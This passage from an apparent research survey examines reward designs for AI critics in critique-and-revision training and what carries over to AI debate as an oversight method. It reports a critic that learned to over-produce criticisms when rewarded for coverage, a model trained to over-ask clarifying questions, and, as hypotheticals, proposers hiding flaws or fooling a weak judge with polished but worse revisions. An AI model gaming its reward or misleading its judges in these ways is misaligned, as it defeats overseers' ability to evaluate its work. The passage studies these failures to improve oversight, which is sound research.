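Of the three rewards, TAIScore did best on every measure. For a single revision, it scored 0.67 points higher than outcome gain and 0.88 higher than critique quality. After the proposer's training, its lead over outcome gain on WritingBench was only 0.33. The team repeated the sampling of texts but apparently not the training, so it is hard to know how much of such a small lead is due to chance. Human readers preferred the TAIScore results to those of the larger untrained critic by 35 to 7, with 7 ties, but they did not compare results from the three rewards.

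The winning reward would probably give the objection about the factor of 8 a low score. A judge who spots the objection's mistake will say that it did not identify a real flaw. The proposer also didn't follow the objection, but defended the step and explained why it was true. Only the improvement counts in the objection's favour. Outcome gain would give it full credit, because that measure does not depend on what the objection says.

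Grading the critique alone also causes problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for covering the points in human critiques and learned to produce far too many criticisms. A stricter measure of overlap led it to keep repeating the same criticism.

A proposer may also be unable to act on a good critique. Kim and colleagues found that replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one improved the judged quality of critiques, but the 8-billion-parameter proposer followed them less faithfully. In one case, the smaller critic recommended a few local changes to a martial-arts story, such as adding a rival, and the proposer made most of them. The larger critic recommended a coordinated redesign of the plot and symbolism, and the proposer carried out only fragments of it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026)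 describes earlier work in which models kept their wrong answers despite targeted critiques written with access to the correct answer. A critic rewarded only for revisions would receive no reward for those critiques.

### Whether any second attempt would help

A revision may be better only because the proposer had another try, in which case the critic deserves no credit. Kim and colleagues tested this by varying what the proposer read before revising. The WritingBench score rose by 0.97 with no critique, by 1.01 with a generic request for clarity and relevance, and by 0.55 with a TAIScore critique of a different text. It rose by 2.78 with a TAIScore critique of the text being revised, so about a third of that gain would have come without a critic. After subtracting the gain from revising with no critique, the TAIScore critic added 1.81 points and the outcome-gain critic 1.14, which makes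 the difference between the two rewards proportionally larger.

The result for mismatched critiques comes closest to a test of wrong objections. Criticism that didn't apply to the text helped less than no criticism. But mismatched criticism is usually irrelevant, whereas the objection about the factor of 8 is mistaken about a step that does need explaining.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, revising helped the proposer a great deal even without a critique. The judge's average preference score for those revisions was 72.6%, where 50% would mean no improvement. Three of the five untrained critics did worse than that. After RCO training, all five did better, by 6 to 12 points.

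In the sarcasm task, the proposer's F1 score fell from 81.1 to 75.9 when it revised its first draft without feedback. With feedback from the trained critic, the revised draft scored 83.1. When a question has only two possible answers, a proposer that reconsiders for no reason can easily switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

Other comparisons find that the content of feedback matters. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), agents in simulated shopping and science tasks gained more from revising with a critic than from trying again with the same computing budget, and the difference was largest late in training. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that in most settings a self-critique step helped more than the extra text alone would explain. The difference can be modest, though. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), one model fixed the problem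 a user had raised in 54.7% of hard cases when it saw the user's feedback and in 48.5% when it didn't.

A trainer can subtract the value of a second attempt without a critique from the critic's reward. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) tried this by running the task with and without each critique, but kept a simpler reward based on the final result because the extra runs took too much compute. Suppose the proposer's success rate is 0.5 without a critique, and three sampled critiques lower it to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Compared with their average, the first critique earns +0.1. Compared with no critique, all three earn negative credit, which shows that the critic is doing harm but doesn't change the ranking of the critiques.

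### Asking a question instead

A critic can also draw a reply without asserting anything false. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant to ask users clarifying questions by crediting each message with what happens later in the conversation. If $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the assistant's message $m_j$, and $g$ is the user's goal, the reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb E_{t^f\sim P(\cdot\mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup t^f\mid g)\big].$$

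Here $t^f$ is a possible continuation of the conversation, which the training program generates with a second model playing the user. $R^*$ scores the whole conversation by adding task success and a rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracting a penalty for length. The program simulates only a few turns ahead to save computation.

In one example, a user asked for code that splits a text file into words. One response wrote the code immediately and guessed at details, such as whether to drop common words, while the other asked the user about them. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code. When the reward measured only immediate success, both responses scored zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward included two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher because the user's answer led to correct code.

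With this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 16.5% of 200 hard mathematics problems in conversation, up from 11.0%. The untrained model solved 12.5% when told to ask questions. In a study with 201 people writing documents, those using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the original.

The trained model also asked too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it failed to answer directly in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. Wu and colleagues report that users complained about having to repeat information. A critic trained this way may waste the judge's time with needless questions, which is a milder fault than making false claims.

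Like counterfactual credit, this reward gives a question no more credit than a wrong objection that draws the same reply, though the length penalty slightly favours the question if it is shorter. The comparison with debate is also limited because a user wants to explain what they need, whereas a proposer with a flaw to hide may evade the question.

### What carries over to debate

The case for rewarding correct judgements carries over best. In both settings, critics can learn to recognise errors when trainers reward them for it directly, as Kenton and colleagues found when they removed persuasion from the critic's task. When trainers instead reward revisions or a judge's change of mind, critics learn this skill only indirectly.

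The effect of false criticism may differ more between cooperative review and debate. A cooperative proposer can accept a wrong objection and make its answer worse. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer rejected the correct answer of 17 circles by misapplying a theorem about triangles, and the proposer changed its answer to 7. A debater has more reason to defend the right answer and supply the missing explanation, so wrong objections may do less harm in debate. But correct objections may also achieve less, because a debater will defend its mistakes too.

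Training can make a cooperative proposer harder to mislead. *ReCrit* (2026) gives a proposer supportive, neutral or opposing feedback at random and rewards it according to how its answer changes. If the reward depended only on the final answer, a proposer that abandoned a right answer under criticism would get the same zero as one that never solved the problem.

Debate could also adopt the practice of scoring revisions without showing the judge the critique. The judge would compare the proposer's original and revised answers, and the critic's reward would depend on the improvement. A spurious critique in harsh language could then sway the judge only by changing the proposer's answer, though a polished but worse revision might still fool a weak judge.

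In a zero-sum game, any improvement that raises the critic's reward lowers the proposer's, so the proposer would need a separate reason to revise. Rewarding both for the improvement would again give the proposer an incentive to leave gaps in its opening. Xu and colleagues' training procedure largely avoids this by rewarding drafts for being right and, separately, rewarding revisions for fixing them. It compares each revision only with other revisions of the same draft, so a proposer gets no credit for leaving gaps to fix.
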